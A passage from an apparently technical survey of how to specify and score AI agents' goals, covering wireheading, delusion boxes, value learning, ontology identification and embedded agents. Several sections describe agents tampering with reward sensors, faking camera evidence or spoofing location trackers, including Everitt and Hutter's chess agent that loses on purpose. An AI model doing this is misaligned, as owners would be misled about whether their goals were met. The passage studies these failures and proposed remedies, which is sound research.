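Including the actions does help the diamond robot. The owner can give a utility of 0 to every history that contains Photo and 1 to Make followed by a report of a diamond, so that Make ranks above Photo. This works because the only way to cheat is a single action, Photo, which the owner can identify in the history. But a real robot's actions are motor commands, and the same command might lift a photograph in front of the lens in one room and wipe the lens in another. The owner would have to know in advance what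 every sequence of commands does in every room. Any sequence that fakes a good history in a way the owner hasn't foreseen still gets the high score.

Every deterministic policy, however pointless its behaviour, maximises some utility function over interaction histories. One such function assigns 1 to histories in which every action is the one the policy would have taken, and 0 to the rest. But no utility function over interaction histories can distinguish two world histories with the same actions and observations, so a goal about something hidden has to rely on an estimate of it.

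Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) makes the general case for utility over reward. Dewey argues that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this doesn't match what people want. His alternative is an agent with a utility function over interaction histories. When the designers can't write the function down, they can give the agent a pool of candidates and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. This *value learner* scores a history $h$ by the average

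$$\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h).$$

If the robot is 90% sure that its owner wants diamonds and 10% sure that she wants graphite, a history that certainly ends with a diamond and no graphite is worth 0.9.

But the weights depend on the history, which the agent influences. Everitt and Hutter give an example with a chess-playing agent that treats its reward as evidence about which utility function is the true one. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the true function, which gives −1 for losing, and 1/3 to another function, which gives +1 for losing. Both give 0 for a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose while setting its reward sensor to 1. A reward of 1 in a lost position is possible only under the second function, so the agent will then be certain that losing is good. Under its initial beliefs, losing is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, but the agent values this plan at 1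 and honest play at 0, so it loses on purpose.

Their remedy is to forbid any action after which the rewards the agent expects to see differ from those implied by its current beliefs about the utility function. In the chess example, the agent is certain it will see a reward of 1 after sabotaging its sensor, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3 in a lost position, so the rule forbids the sabotage. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward agent always chose a state in which its sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, an agent following the rule could choose only states with accurate sensors. The result covers agents that act once, and it assumes that the rewards the agent expects match its beliefs about the utility function whenever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this match in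 general.

### Utility computed through a model

If the goal is about something hidden, the most accurate score for an interaction history is the expected utility given that history. The probability of a diamond is $0.72/0.74\approx0.97$ after Make and a report of a diamond, about 0.31 after Make and the opposite report, and 0 after Photo. Weighted by how often each report follows Make, the first two probabilities average to exactly 0.8. This function of the interaction history therefore ranks the three actions in the same order as the real goal, but calculating it requires a model of the press and the camera.

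Hibbard turned this into a general recipe, the *model-based utility function*. The agent first uses its history $h$ to find the most probable program $q$ for the environment. It then considers the hidden sequences of states $z$ that the program could have gone through, and averages their utilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

He demonstrates it in a small world with three bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $s$ becomes 1 if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was 1, and 0 otherwise. 1% of the time, it takes the opposite value instead. The new $r$ is the old $s$, and the new $v$ is the old $r$. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and it earns a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches $r$. It can also overwrite what it sees with any values, which gives it a delusion box.

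An agent that keeps observing always knows $r$, because $r$ equals the value of $s$ one step earlier. An agent that overwrites its observations can still calculate the sequence, but it misses the random errors, which have a 1% chance of occurring at each step. After 100 steps there is only a 37% chance that none has occurred ($0.99^{100}$), and in the long run the agent does hardly better than a coin toss. Hibbard's agent foresees this and leaves its observations alone because it needs the information to do well. If there were no random errors, an agent that had learned the rule could guess correctly without observing, and its utility function would give it no reason to keep observing.

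Hibbard supports his proposal with worked examples and doesn't claim a proof for a broad class of agents. In the three-bit example, the model stays fixed after a training period, although he thinks real agents should often keep learning. The designer must describe the goal before the agent has a model, so Hibbard's utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent then has to find exactly one such variable in what it has learned. Finding a diamond in a learned model of physics is a separate and much harder problem.

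A more basic objection is that the agent maximises utility in its model rather than in the world. Hibbard himself points out that the $r$ in his agent's utility function is the variable in the model. Suppose the diamond robot has learned a crude model that doesn't distinguish diamonds from pictures of diamonds. In that model, Photo is certain to produce a diamond, so the robot covers the lens and assigns itself a utility of 1. It behaves just like a wireheading robot, although it isn't trying to deceive anyone and has achieved its goal according to its model.

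Hibbard answers in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an inaccurate model leads to serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair defence of using model-based utility to build agents, since every agent that plans needs a decent model, but it doesn't justify using the agent's own figure as a score. A robot that doesn't know its press is unplugged still values Make at 0.8, when the true value is 0. To measure how well the robot achieves its goal, an evaluator has to apply $u$ to their own model of the room, which may also be wrong but doesn't automatically share the robot's mistakes.

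### Goals that unfold over time

Some goals depend on how things happen. If the owner wants a robot to visit room A, later visit room B, and never enter room C, its final position doesn't show whether it has done so. *Temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, is a language for such conditions. With $\mathbf F$ for "now or at some later time", $\mathbf G$ for "now and at all later times" and $\neg$ for "not", the instruction becomes

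$$\mathbf F(A\wedge\mathbf F B)\;\wedge\;\mathbf G\,\neg C.$$

The first part requires a moment when the robot is in A and from which it later reaches B. The second part keeps it out of C throughout. If we give a world history a utility of 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, the formula becomes a utility function. Now compare two traces, which both start and end in the hall:

| Trace | Reward of 1 per step in B | Formula |
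| --- | --- | --- |
| Hall, A, hall, B, hall | 1 | True |
| Hall, B, hall, A, hall | 1 | False |

Adding rewards for the other rooms doesn't help. Each room appears the same number of times in both traces, so any fixed rewards for the rooms give the traces equal totals.

The formula is about where the robot went, so tampering with a sensor doesn't make a false formula true. But an automatic checker usually relies on a sensor to determine which room the robot is in. If the robot can make its location tracker show A, it can pass the check without visiting A. The same vulnerability exists wherever a goal is checked using observations of events instead of the events themselves.

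The traces also give a test for the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising a sum of rewards can express any goal. Bowling and colleagues show how far each of their conditions takes us. The first four, which guarantee a utility function $u$ over histories, are already enough for a reward that may depend on everything so far. If $h$ is the history and $t$ the next step, we can pay the agent the change in utility:

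$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

In the sum, each term cancels part of the next, so the total is the final utility minus the utility of the empty history. But the agent, or whoever rewards it, may need a complete memory of the past to compute the reward.

A reward that depends only on the latest step is what reinforcement learning normally uses, and it is called a *Markov reward*. It requires the fifth condition, under which the utility of a step $t$ followed by a history $h$ splits into two parts:

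$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must therefore multiply the difference between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. The instruction about the rooms violates this. "Go to B" and "stay in the hall" both have a utility of 0 on their own, because neither includes A. If we add a visit to A at the start of each, the first rises to 1 and the second stays at 0. No discount can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1, so no Markov reward based on the current room can express the goal, with or without discounting.

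Adding a little memory fixes this. The owner can keep a record with four possible entries: nothing achieved yet, A visited, B visited after A, and C entered. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the record first reaches "B visited after A", −1 if it enters C after that, and 0 otherwise. Its total is then 1 for exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The reward now depends only on the latest step and the record. This fits the version of the hypothesis in which an outside observer gives the reward and sees more than the agent does. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar repair for goals that penalise risk.

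David Abel and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), had already shown that Markov rewards can't express some tasks even in small, fully known environments. One kind of failure occurs when a robot alternates between two rooms and should leave the light on in exactly one of them, no matter which, but its reward depends only on the room and what it does with the light there. The two good patterns, on–off and off–on, together use the same four rewards as the two bad ones, on–on and off–off. The two pairs therefore have equal totals, so the good patterns can't both earn more than both bad ones. The paper also gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a suitable reward exists and constructing one if it does.

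Adding memory doesn't make a goal expressible as a reward if the goal violates one of the first four conditions. Suppose the owner wants as many diamonds as possible on average, but average energy use must not exceed 1 unit. Plan X makes 3 diamonds and uses 2 units, plan Y makes 1 diamond and uses 1 unit, and plan Z makes nothing and uses nothing. The owner prefers Y to X, because X breaks the limit. Now suppose one coin toss chooses between X and Z, and another between Y and Z. The first averages 1.5 diamonds for 1 unit and the second 0.5 diamonds for half a unit, so the owner prefers the mixture with X. This violates independence, because mixing each plan with the same third option has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that limits on averages can conflict with expected utility, so no reward can express this goal. A large penalty for every run that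 exceeds 1 unit would be a utility function, but would express a different goal.

### Histories without an end, and histories that end early

Formulas like "never C" raise another problem if the robot runs forever. However long it has stayed out of C, it could still enter the room tomorrow and change the utility from 1 to 0. Wyeth and Hutter faced this problem when they extended AIXI from rewards to utility functions over interaction histories. They require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that as more of a history is settled, the difference the rest can make to its utility shrinks to zero. Under this condition they prove that an optimal policy exists.

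Without it, there may be no optimal policy. In the paper's example, the agent gets a single payment of $1-1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$. It should take the action at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. The same can happen with a simple temporal goal. Suppose the goal is that a diamond eventually exists, and a robot has a press that can be used only once and makes a diamond with probability $1-1/t$ after warming up for $t$ minutes. Each extra minute improves the odds, but a robot that always waits for better odds never makes a diamond. In such a world, policies can approach a limit but none reaches it, so there is no highest achievable score to measure an agent against.

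Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. If the robot can stay out of C, doing so is the best policy for "never C". A fixed deadline also removes the difficulty, since nothing after the deadline counts. Another option is to penalize later violations less, for instance with a penalty of $2^{-t}$ for a first visit to C at step $t$. But the penalty at step 20 is then only about a millionth, so a robot with even a little to gain in C will go in.

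Histories can also end early. AIXI considers every program that might be its environment. Some of those programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can sum to less than 1. Many researchers treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives the reward. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. If the agent gets no reward after the end, always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3.

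Wyeth and Hutter propose another reading, in which the missing probability means only that the program has stopped predicting. The agent then assumes the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. In this example the lowest reward is 1 per step, so even the worst continuation has positive value. Including it raises the value of action 2 by 2/3, to 4/3, which makes action 2 the better choice. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, but they also don't think ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst.

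For a goal about the world, the agent's death need not have zero utility. If the robot breaks down right after the press has worked, its interaction history stops, but the diamond is still on the table, so a utility function over world histories gives that outcome a 1.

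## Finding the goal's terms in a model of the world

To score that last history as a 1, an evaluator has to find the diamond in it. This was easy for the diamond robot because its table recorded whether there was a diamond. In a general measure, each possible world is a program, as in the Legg–Hutter sum, and the evaluator has only the program, the contents of its memory and a log of the agent's actions and observations. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties that a model or a goal refers to, and *ontology identification* means finding the goal's ontology inside such a program.

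Soares picked a goal that leaves little room for argument about words. He defines diamond by its atomic structure, so an agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, integrated over time:

$$U=\int_0^{T} N(t)\,dt,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of such atoms at time $t$. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ carbon atoms, nearly all of them bound to four others, so each second of its existence adds about $10^{22}$ to the score. (The formula also gives credit for neopentane, a flammable gas with one such atom in each molecule.)

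Suppose two programs predict the world equally well. One keeps a list of atoms, with each atom's element and position in its own row. The other divides space into tiny cells and stores the contents of each cell. A routine that looks for rows marked "carbon" with four carbon neighbours within 1.6 ångströms finds every diamond in the list and nothing in the grid, although both programs describe the same stones. The goal is exact, but it can't be evaluated on the grid until somebody writes another routine. The sum contains infinitely many programs, and most of them represent the world in ways nobody has thought of. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists this as an open problem and also includes the question of which types of world model allow a solution at all.

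### When the physics changes

A better model may not contain atoms in the old sense, which is a harder problem than a different memory layout. In a simple atomic model, two atoms are either bound or not, but in quantum mechanics a bond depends on how electrons spread out between nuclei, and it weakens gradually as the nuclei move apart. Neighbouring nuclei in a diamond are about 1.54 ångströms apart. Defining a bond by a cutoff distance of 1.8 ångströms will give a different count than a cutoff of 2.2 for a crystal that is melting or under great strain. A quantum state can also combine an arrangement in which an atom has four carbon neighbours with one in which it has three, and the goal doesn't specify how to count that atom.

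Soares expects an accurate quantum model to contain systems that correspond to atoms in some way, much as an atomic model contains systems that correspond to water, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases. Jewellers can ignore these cases because any sensible cutoff gives nearly the same count for a stone on a table. Edge cases matter more when an agent maximises the score, because the agent will make badly stretched bonds if they count and are easier to make than good ones.

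The phrase "integrated over time" has a similar problem under relativity. A diamond that flies at 80% of the speed of light for ten years on the laboratory's clock ages only six years on its own. Suppose diamonds slowly wear out. If the goal uses the laboratory's clock, an agent can gain by keeping its diamonds in flight, where they last longer. If the goal uses each diamond's own clock, with a fixed deadline on the laboratory's clock, the agent can gain by keeping them still. Relativity gives an exact formula for converting between the two clocks' readings, but it doesn't determine which clock the owner meant.

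### De Blanc's procedure

When an agent replaces its model, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to carry the utility function from the old model $O_0$ to the new model $O_1$. Both models have finitely many hidden states. In each model, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state for each action $x$, and a table $A$ gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state.

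The idea is to translate each new state into old ones and then apply the old utility function. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns each new state $s$ a probability distribution over old states $s'$. The new utility is the average

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s').$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models are the same apart from the names, $\phi$ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. De Blanc expects a near match because both models describe the same reality.

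To find $\phi$, he also introduces a map $\phi^{-1}$ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse, and asks how well each model can simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it with $\phi$, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should agree on what the agent will observe. Together these conditions amount to minimising

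$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

Here $D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, summed over the columns of the tables. It is zero if the approximation $q$ equals the true distribution $p$, and it grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that occur under $p$.

De Blanc tried this on a robot in a corridor. The robot believes that the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five cells. A simple search from random starting points, run ten times, found several local optima, and the best one gave this translation:

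| New cell | Old cell, with probability | Utility for the goal "right end" | Utility if the goal were the old cell's number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The robot should still go to the right end, as expected. The values in the last column, an extra case, also look reasonable. But the maps are less faithful than they appear from the table. In the new model, a robot that steps right from new cell 2 always lands in cell 3, but going through the old model puts it in cell 3 only 28% of the time and in cell 4 the other 72%. The goal still carries over well because it concerns an end of the corridor, which the robot can see.

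De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors, motors and time steps stay the same. In an online thread about the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader called the search for such algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology raises many hard philosophical questions. Another reader asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The choice matters because the divergence is 1 bit when the truth is certain and the approximation splits evenly between two outcomes, but infinite when the truth is an even split and the approximation is certain. De Blanc treats the models' own tables as the truth, so his criterion favours translations that spread probability over several outcomes.

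Even a map between models that everyone accepts can fail to determine the new utility function. Suppose a line with positions 0 to 9 turns out to have positions 0 to 99, and $\phi$ sends each block of ten to one old position. If utility was the position's number, the translated utility is a step function, where moving from 30 to 39 gains nothing and moving from 39 to 40 gains 1. A linear function that rises by 0.1 per position can have the same average over every block. Most people would prefer the linear function, but neither model includes this preference for smooth utility functions over jagged ones.

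### Two kinds of carbon

The choice of translation can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose the goal is to make as much carbon as possible, and a new model splits carbon into two kinds, light and heavy. Agent 1 has made 60 units of light carbon and 40 of heavy. Agent 2 has made 70 units of light carbon and none of heavy. If a unit of heavy carbon counts as $w$ units of light, agent 1 scores $60+40w$ and agent 2 scores 70.

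| Weight of heavy carbon | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (both kinds count) | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 70 |
| 0 (only light carbon counts) | 60 | 70 |

The agents and the world are the same in every row. The old goal doesn't determine $w$, because its author had only one word for both kinds.

De Blanc's procedure suggests $w=1$ if both kinds behave as the old model predicted for carbon, since $\phi$ would then translate both as "carbon". That default is sensible but can be wrong. Carbon-14, for example, bonds in almost the same way as other kinds of carbon but is radioactive. An owner who wants diamonds for cutting glass might count carbon-14, while one who wants to wear them might not, and the utility function doesn't specify what the diamonds are for.

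### A utility function for every possible world

One way to avoid translating a goal later is to define it on all possible worlds from the start. A 2014 LessWrong proposal uses this approach for the utility function of an intelligence score that covers agents inside their own worlds. Its example is an agent that cares about the *Game of Life*, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid, and the agent wants as many gliders as possible but gives later ones less weight.

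A possible world in this setting is any infinite sequence of numbers. The construction has three steps:

1. Fix a decoding that turns every such sequence into a history of live and dead cells.
2. Separate the cells that obey the rules of Life from those that break them, and score the lawful part by its gliders.
3. Choose a rule for the lawless part, and add its value to the score.

The proposal offers several rules for the third step. Lawless cells can contribute nothing, each can have a fixed value, or the value can depend on the area of the boundary between the lawful and lawless parts, with time as one of the dimensions.

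A small example shows that this rule can change which world scores higher. World P has three gliders and a two-by-two patch that breaks the rules for three steps, which makes 12 lawless cells with a boundary of 32. World Q has two gliders and no violations. The scores here omit the discount for later events. With no penalty for lawless cells, P scores 3 and Q scores 2. With a penalty of 0.1 per lawless cell, P scores 1.8, which is lower than Q. With a penalty of 0.02 per unit of boundary instead, P scores 2.36, which is again higher than Q. An agent with the penalty of 0.1 would give up a glider to prevent that patch, even though its owner asked only for gliders.

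The decoding is also a free choice. According to the 2014 proposal, this choice makes little difference under a simplicity prior. If a program's output looks like Life only under some other simple decoding, a second program can produce the converted output, and its weight is lower by only a constant factor. As with the choice of reference machine, that factor can be large. The argument also concerns averages over all worlds. For an evaluator scoring one particular world, the decoding determines whether that world contains any gliders.

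The problem is worse for a goal about diamonds. If the reference world runs on simple atomic physics, a quantum world breaks its rules almost everywhere, and there may be no part that follows them. The evaluator could choose a decoding that identifies approximate atoms in a quantum state, but writing that decoding is itself ontology identification. The proposal acknowledges that the ontology problem returns in a different form.

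### Programs that fit the camera but not the room

Mennen suggested a more direct way to give AIXI a goal about the world in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*. Everything that happens depends on the program $q$ that runs the world and on the agent's actions $y$, so the utility function should take those two as its inputs. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,y)$$

over the programs that fit its history so far, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program. Hibbard's model-based utility similarly looks inside a model, but only inside the most probable one. Because a program has a complete internal state, $U$ can depend on things the agent will never see. A probability distribution over observations may have no such state to look at.

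A later LessWrong post developed this proposal. A commenter agreed that it works if AIXI's assumptions are literally true, with the agent running on an infinitely powerful computer and the world on an ordinary one, but objected that the real environment is at least as hard to compute as the agent. In that case none of the agent's programs is the true environment, so the agent applies $U$ only to approximations of the world. These were kept because they predicted its observations well, and nothing guarantees that they also get the utility right. One could require $U$ to change only a little between the truth and a good approximation, but the commenter replied that this assumes the hard part is already solved.

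Suppose a diamond lies in a closed drawer that nobody will open again. One program simulates the inside of the drawer and another doesn't, and both predict the camera's images perfectly. If the program that omits the inside is 20 bits shorter, it has about a million times the other's weight, so the agent assigns almost no value to the diamond.

Favouring simple programs gives some protection here, because a program that applies the same laws everywhere is often shorter than one with an exception for drawers, and AIXI doesn't penalise programs for running slowly. But a real agent has limited computing power, and it can save a lot of computation by not simulating what it will never observe. Video games do the same when they skip drawing whatever lies outside the player's view.

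### Do good models share the goal's terms?

Soares finds it intuitively plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. On this view, ontology identification is difficult but has an answer. The opposing view draws on the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who popularised the point that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. If so, there may be no fact about which part of a new model corresponds to "carbon" in the old one.

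Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when a term is certain to carry over. Alice and Bob have models that make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the connection between them with a hidden, or *latent*, variable. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
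- *Redundancy*: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

If both conditions hold, Alice can be sure that $\Lambda$ is a function of any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must carry everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, which includes $\Lambda$ by redundancy. Alice has this guarantee only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda$, because Bob could use either one as his variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

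If a stone is cut in two and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are tests of the halves, either test shows whether the material is diamond. If the material also accounts for everything the tests have in common, "diamond or not" is a natural latent. The quantity in Soares's formula, the number of carbon atoms bound to four others, is not a natural latent for these observations because testing one half doesn't show how many atoms the other has. The theorem therefore covers the kind of stone but not that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell note that some sets of observations have no natural latent. Their result also guarantees only that a translation exists, so somebody still has to find it.

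Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds share many concepts in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have worked out most of the possible meanings. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they become more capable.

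The evidence for that hypothesis has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Networks, including those for different kinds of data, still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of models and reports that alignment weakens as the test of agreement becomes stricter. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the tests in a hierarchy. The original hypothesis rests on the overlap of neighbours, which they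 place near the bottom, but it predicts agreement at the top.

Agreement about neighbours would help an evaluator find roughly where a model represents diamonds, but a utility function must also define what counts as diamond and how to measure the amount. Even if heavy carbon is the nearest thing to light carbon in two models, that gives no reason to set $w$ at 1 rather than 0.2. These comparisons also involve networks that people built at about the same time, so they are weak evidence about a model that uses physics nobody has discovered yet.

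Some goals refer to things that turn out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Suppose a merchant of the time had built a machine to keep as much phlogiston as possible in his warehouse. After the discovery of oxygen, the machine could keep protecting whatever can still burn, since that was what the chemists had been tracking, or it could conclude that phlogiston doesn't exist and every outcome is worth zero. Translating the goal in a way that preserves the old model's successful predictions favours protecting the fuel, which is probably what the merchant wanted. If he had valued phlogiston for its own sake, nothing in modern chemistry would correspond to his goal.

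## Scoring an agent that is part of the world it acts on

An evaluator who can find the diamonds in any world still has to work out which worlds result from running the agent. The Legg–Hutter measure treats the agent as separate from the world, but real agents are computers or bodies. They use power, give off heat and sometimes break, and a log of their actions and observations may not record any of this. An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the environment it acts on.

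### The Heating Up game

Soares illustrates the difficulty with a small game. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can choose action P and get one prize, or choose X, which cracks the box open and gets all ten. X requires reversing a hash, a function that is easy to compute forwards and extremely hard to compute backwards. The box also has a thermometer, and if the agent heats up too much, the box destroys the prizes. The agent therefore scores 1 for taking one prize, 10 for cracking the box and 0 for overheating.

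Suppose three programs play on the same computer. Program A chooses P straight away and gets 1. Program B tries every possible input until it has reversed the hash, which overheats the computer, and gets 0. Program C uses a method that needs far fewer operations. It gives the same answer as B at the same moment, but the computer stays cool and C gets 10.

As input–output rules, B and C are the same policy $\pi$. The value $V(\pi,\mu)$ depends only on the policy and the environment $\mu$, so no $\mu$ can give B a value of 0 and C a value of 10. B and C have the same value in every environment, and therefore the same sum of values over many environments.

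One repair is to count heat as part of the action, so that B sends "X, hot" and C sends "X, cool". The environment can then give each the right reward. But a rule that sends "X, cool" for every box, however hard the hash, also gets full marks under the repaired measure, and perhaps no program on a real computer can follow that rule. Russell and Subramanian avoid part of the problem by scoring programs that run on a particular machine, so a mail sorter loses points for being slow. A designer could add a heat limit to that machine's description, but the machine would still be outside the environment, where nothing in the room could damage it.

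Soares argues that the evaluator has to locate the agent inside the environment and then score it by what it "could have done". Neither step has an accepted definition. Most computable worlds don't contain program A, and it is unclear what containing it means. Under a loose enough decoding, the motion of the atoms in a brick counts as running any short program. The second step requires asking what would have happened if A had chosen X, but A is deterministic and always chooses P, so this is like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54.

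### Scoring the bits that go into the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) move the agent into the environment in stages. They start with a program that has limited time and memory and may rewrite itself. Next, they give the environment access to the program. At each step the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run, which it may have altered. Even at this stage, no agent can do well in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that checks for its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever while giving every other agent a reward of 1.

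At that stage a separate machine still does the agent's computing. In the final version the environment does it. Let $\pi_1$ be the string of bits that the programmers put into the world, and $\pi_t$ the contents of that part of the world at step $t$. The value is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state, $u$ is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the states so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over all steps. The best agent is the $\pi_1$ with the highest value among all strings up to a chosen length. The length is limited because the best string might otherwise be infinitely long.

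The formula has no actions or observations, because physics determines everything after the first step. It is enough to distinguish B from C. Suppose the evaluator's $\rho$ gives B a 95% chance of overheating and C a 20% chance. Counted in prizes, A scores 1, B scores $0.05\times10=0.5$ and C scores $0.8\times10=8$.

Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life. The agent is a square of cells that contains a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives, and gliders from outside can destroy it. A good starting square may have to detect and avoid gliders.

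The formula also doesn't specify where the agent is after the first step. In principle, $\pi_t$ can cover the whole environment from then on. If the goal is diamonds, a program that crashes immediately but happens to trip a switch that starts a diamond press gets full credit. Orseau and Ring say their framework lets people ask, among other things, what an agent is and what it means for one to die. They define the value of putting certain bits in a certain place, which may be all that an owner who wants diamonds cares about.

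Critics commonly object that $\rho$ could be anything. Soares objects that the evaluator has to supply a distribution that already contains their beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". This is hardly a defect when scoring one robot in one room, since any expected utility requires probabilities from somewhere, but it matters more for a general measure. An evaluator who expects good ventilation will rank B far above A, and the definition provides no basis for calling that evaluator wrong.

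### Evidential and causal scores

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, a LessWrong post by a writer known as Squark, tries to narrow down $\rho$. It begins with five problems in the Legg–Hutter measure:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | The agent may use unlimited computing power, as AIXI does | Score programs of limited length on a fixed machine |
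| Duality | Nothing in the world can damage the agent, not even a falling anvil | Make the agent part of the world |
| Ontology | Utility depends on actions and observations, which invites wireheading | Let utility depend on the contents of a world model |
| Degeneracy | For some utility functions a trivial agent is optimal | None in this post |
| Verifiability | Evolution produced intelligence with limited computing power, but the score is far too expensive to compute | None in this post |

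Degeneracy is a problem only for measuring intelligence. If the goal is that nothing in the room moves, a brick achieves it and should get the highest score on a measure of goal achievement.

Squark's replacement for $\rho$ starts from a rough model of how the world works. The evaluator supposes that the world has followed this model for $t$ steps and then applies a simplicity prior to what comes next. A larger $t$ expresses more confidence in the model. At step $t$, some part of the world's state contains the agent's program. The score of a program $Q$ is the expected utility if that part contains $Q$, and there is more than one way to read the "if":

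$$I_{\mathrm{EDT}}(Q)=\mathbf E[U\mid \text{program}=Q],\qquad I_{\mathrm{CDT}}(Q)=\mathbf E[U\mid \text{program set to }Q].$$

The first score averages over the worlds in which the program turned out to be $Q$. The second considers all the worlds and replaces whatever program each contained with $Q$ at step $t$, through an intervention from outside the world. The scores correspond respectively to *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news, and *causal decision theory*, which recommends the action with the best effects.

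The evidential score can reward a program for the company it keeps. Suppose half of all factories are careful, with presses that work 80% of the time, and half are careless, with presses that work 30% of the time. Programs 1 and 2 both run the press and differ only in a comment that the computer ignores. Careful factories install program 1 in 90% of their robots, and careless ones install it in 10%. The rest get program 2. Then

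$$I_{\mathrm{EDT}}(1)=0.9(0.8)+0.1(0.3)=0.75,\qquad I_{\mathrm{EDT}}(2)=0.1(0.8)+0.9(0.3)=0.35.$$

The causal score is 0.55 for both, which is clearly the better answer for an owner who is deciding what to install.

### A program that someone predicts

The causal score works poorly when something has predicted what the program will do. Suppose a predictor puts 100 in a closed box if it expects the program to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A second box always holds 1. The program can take the closed box alone or both boxes. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory.

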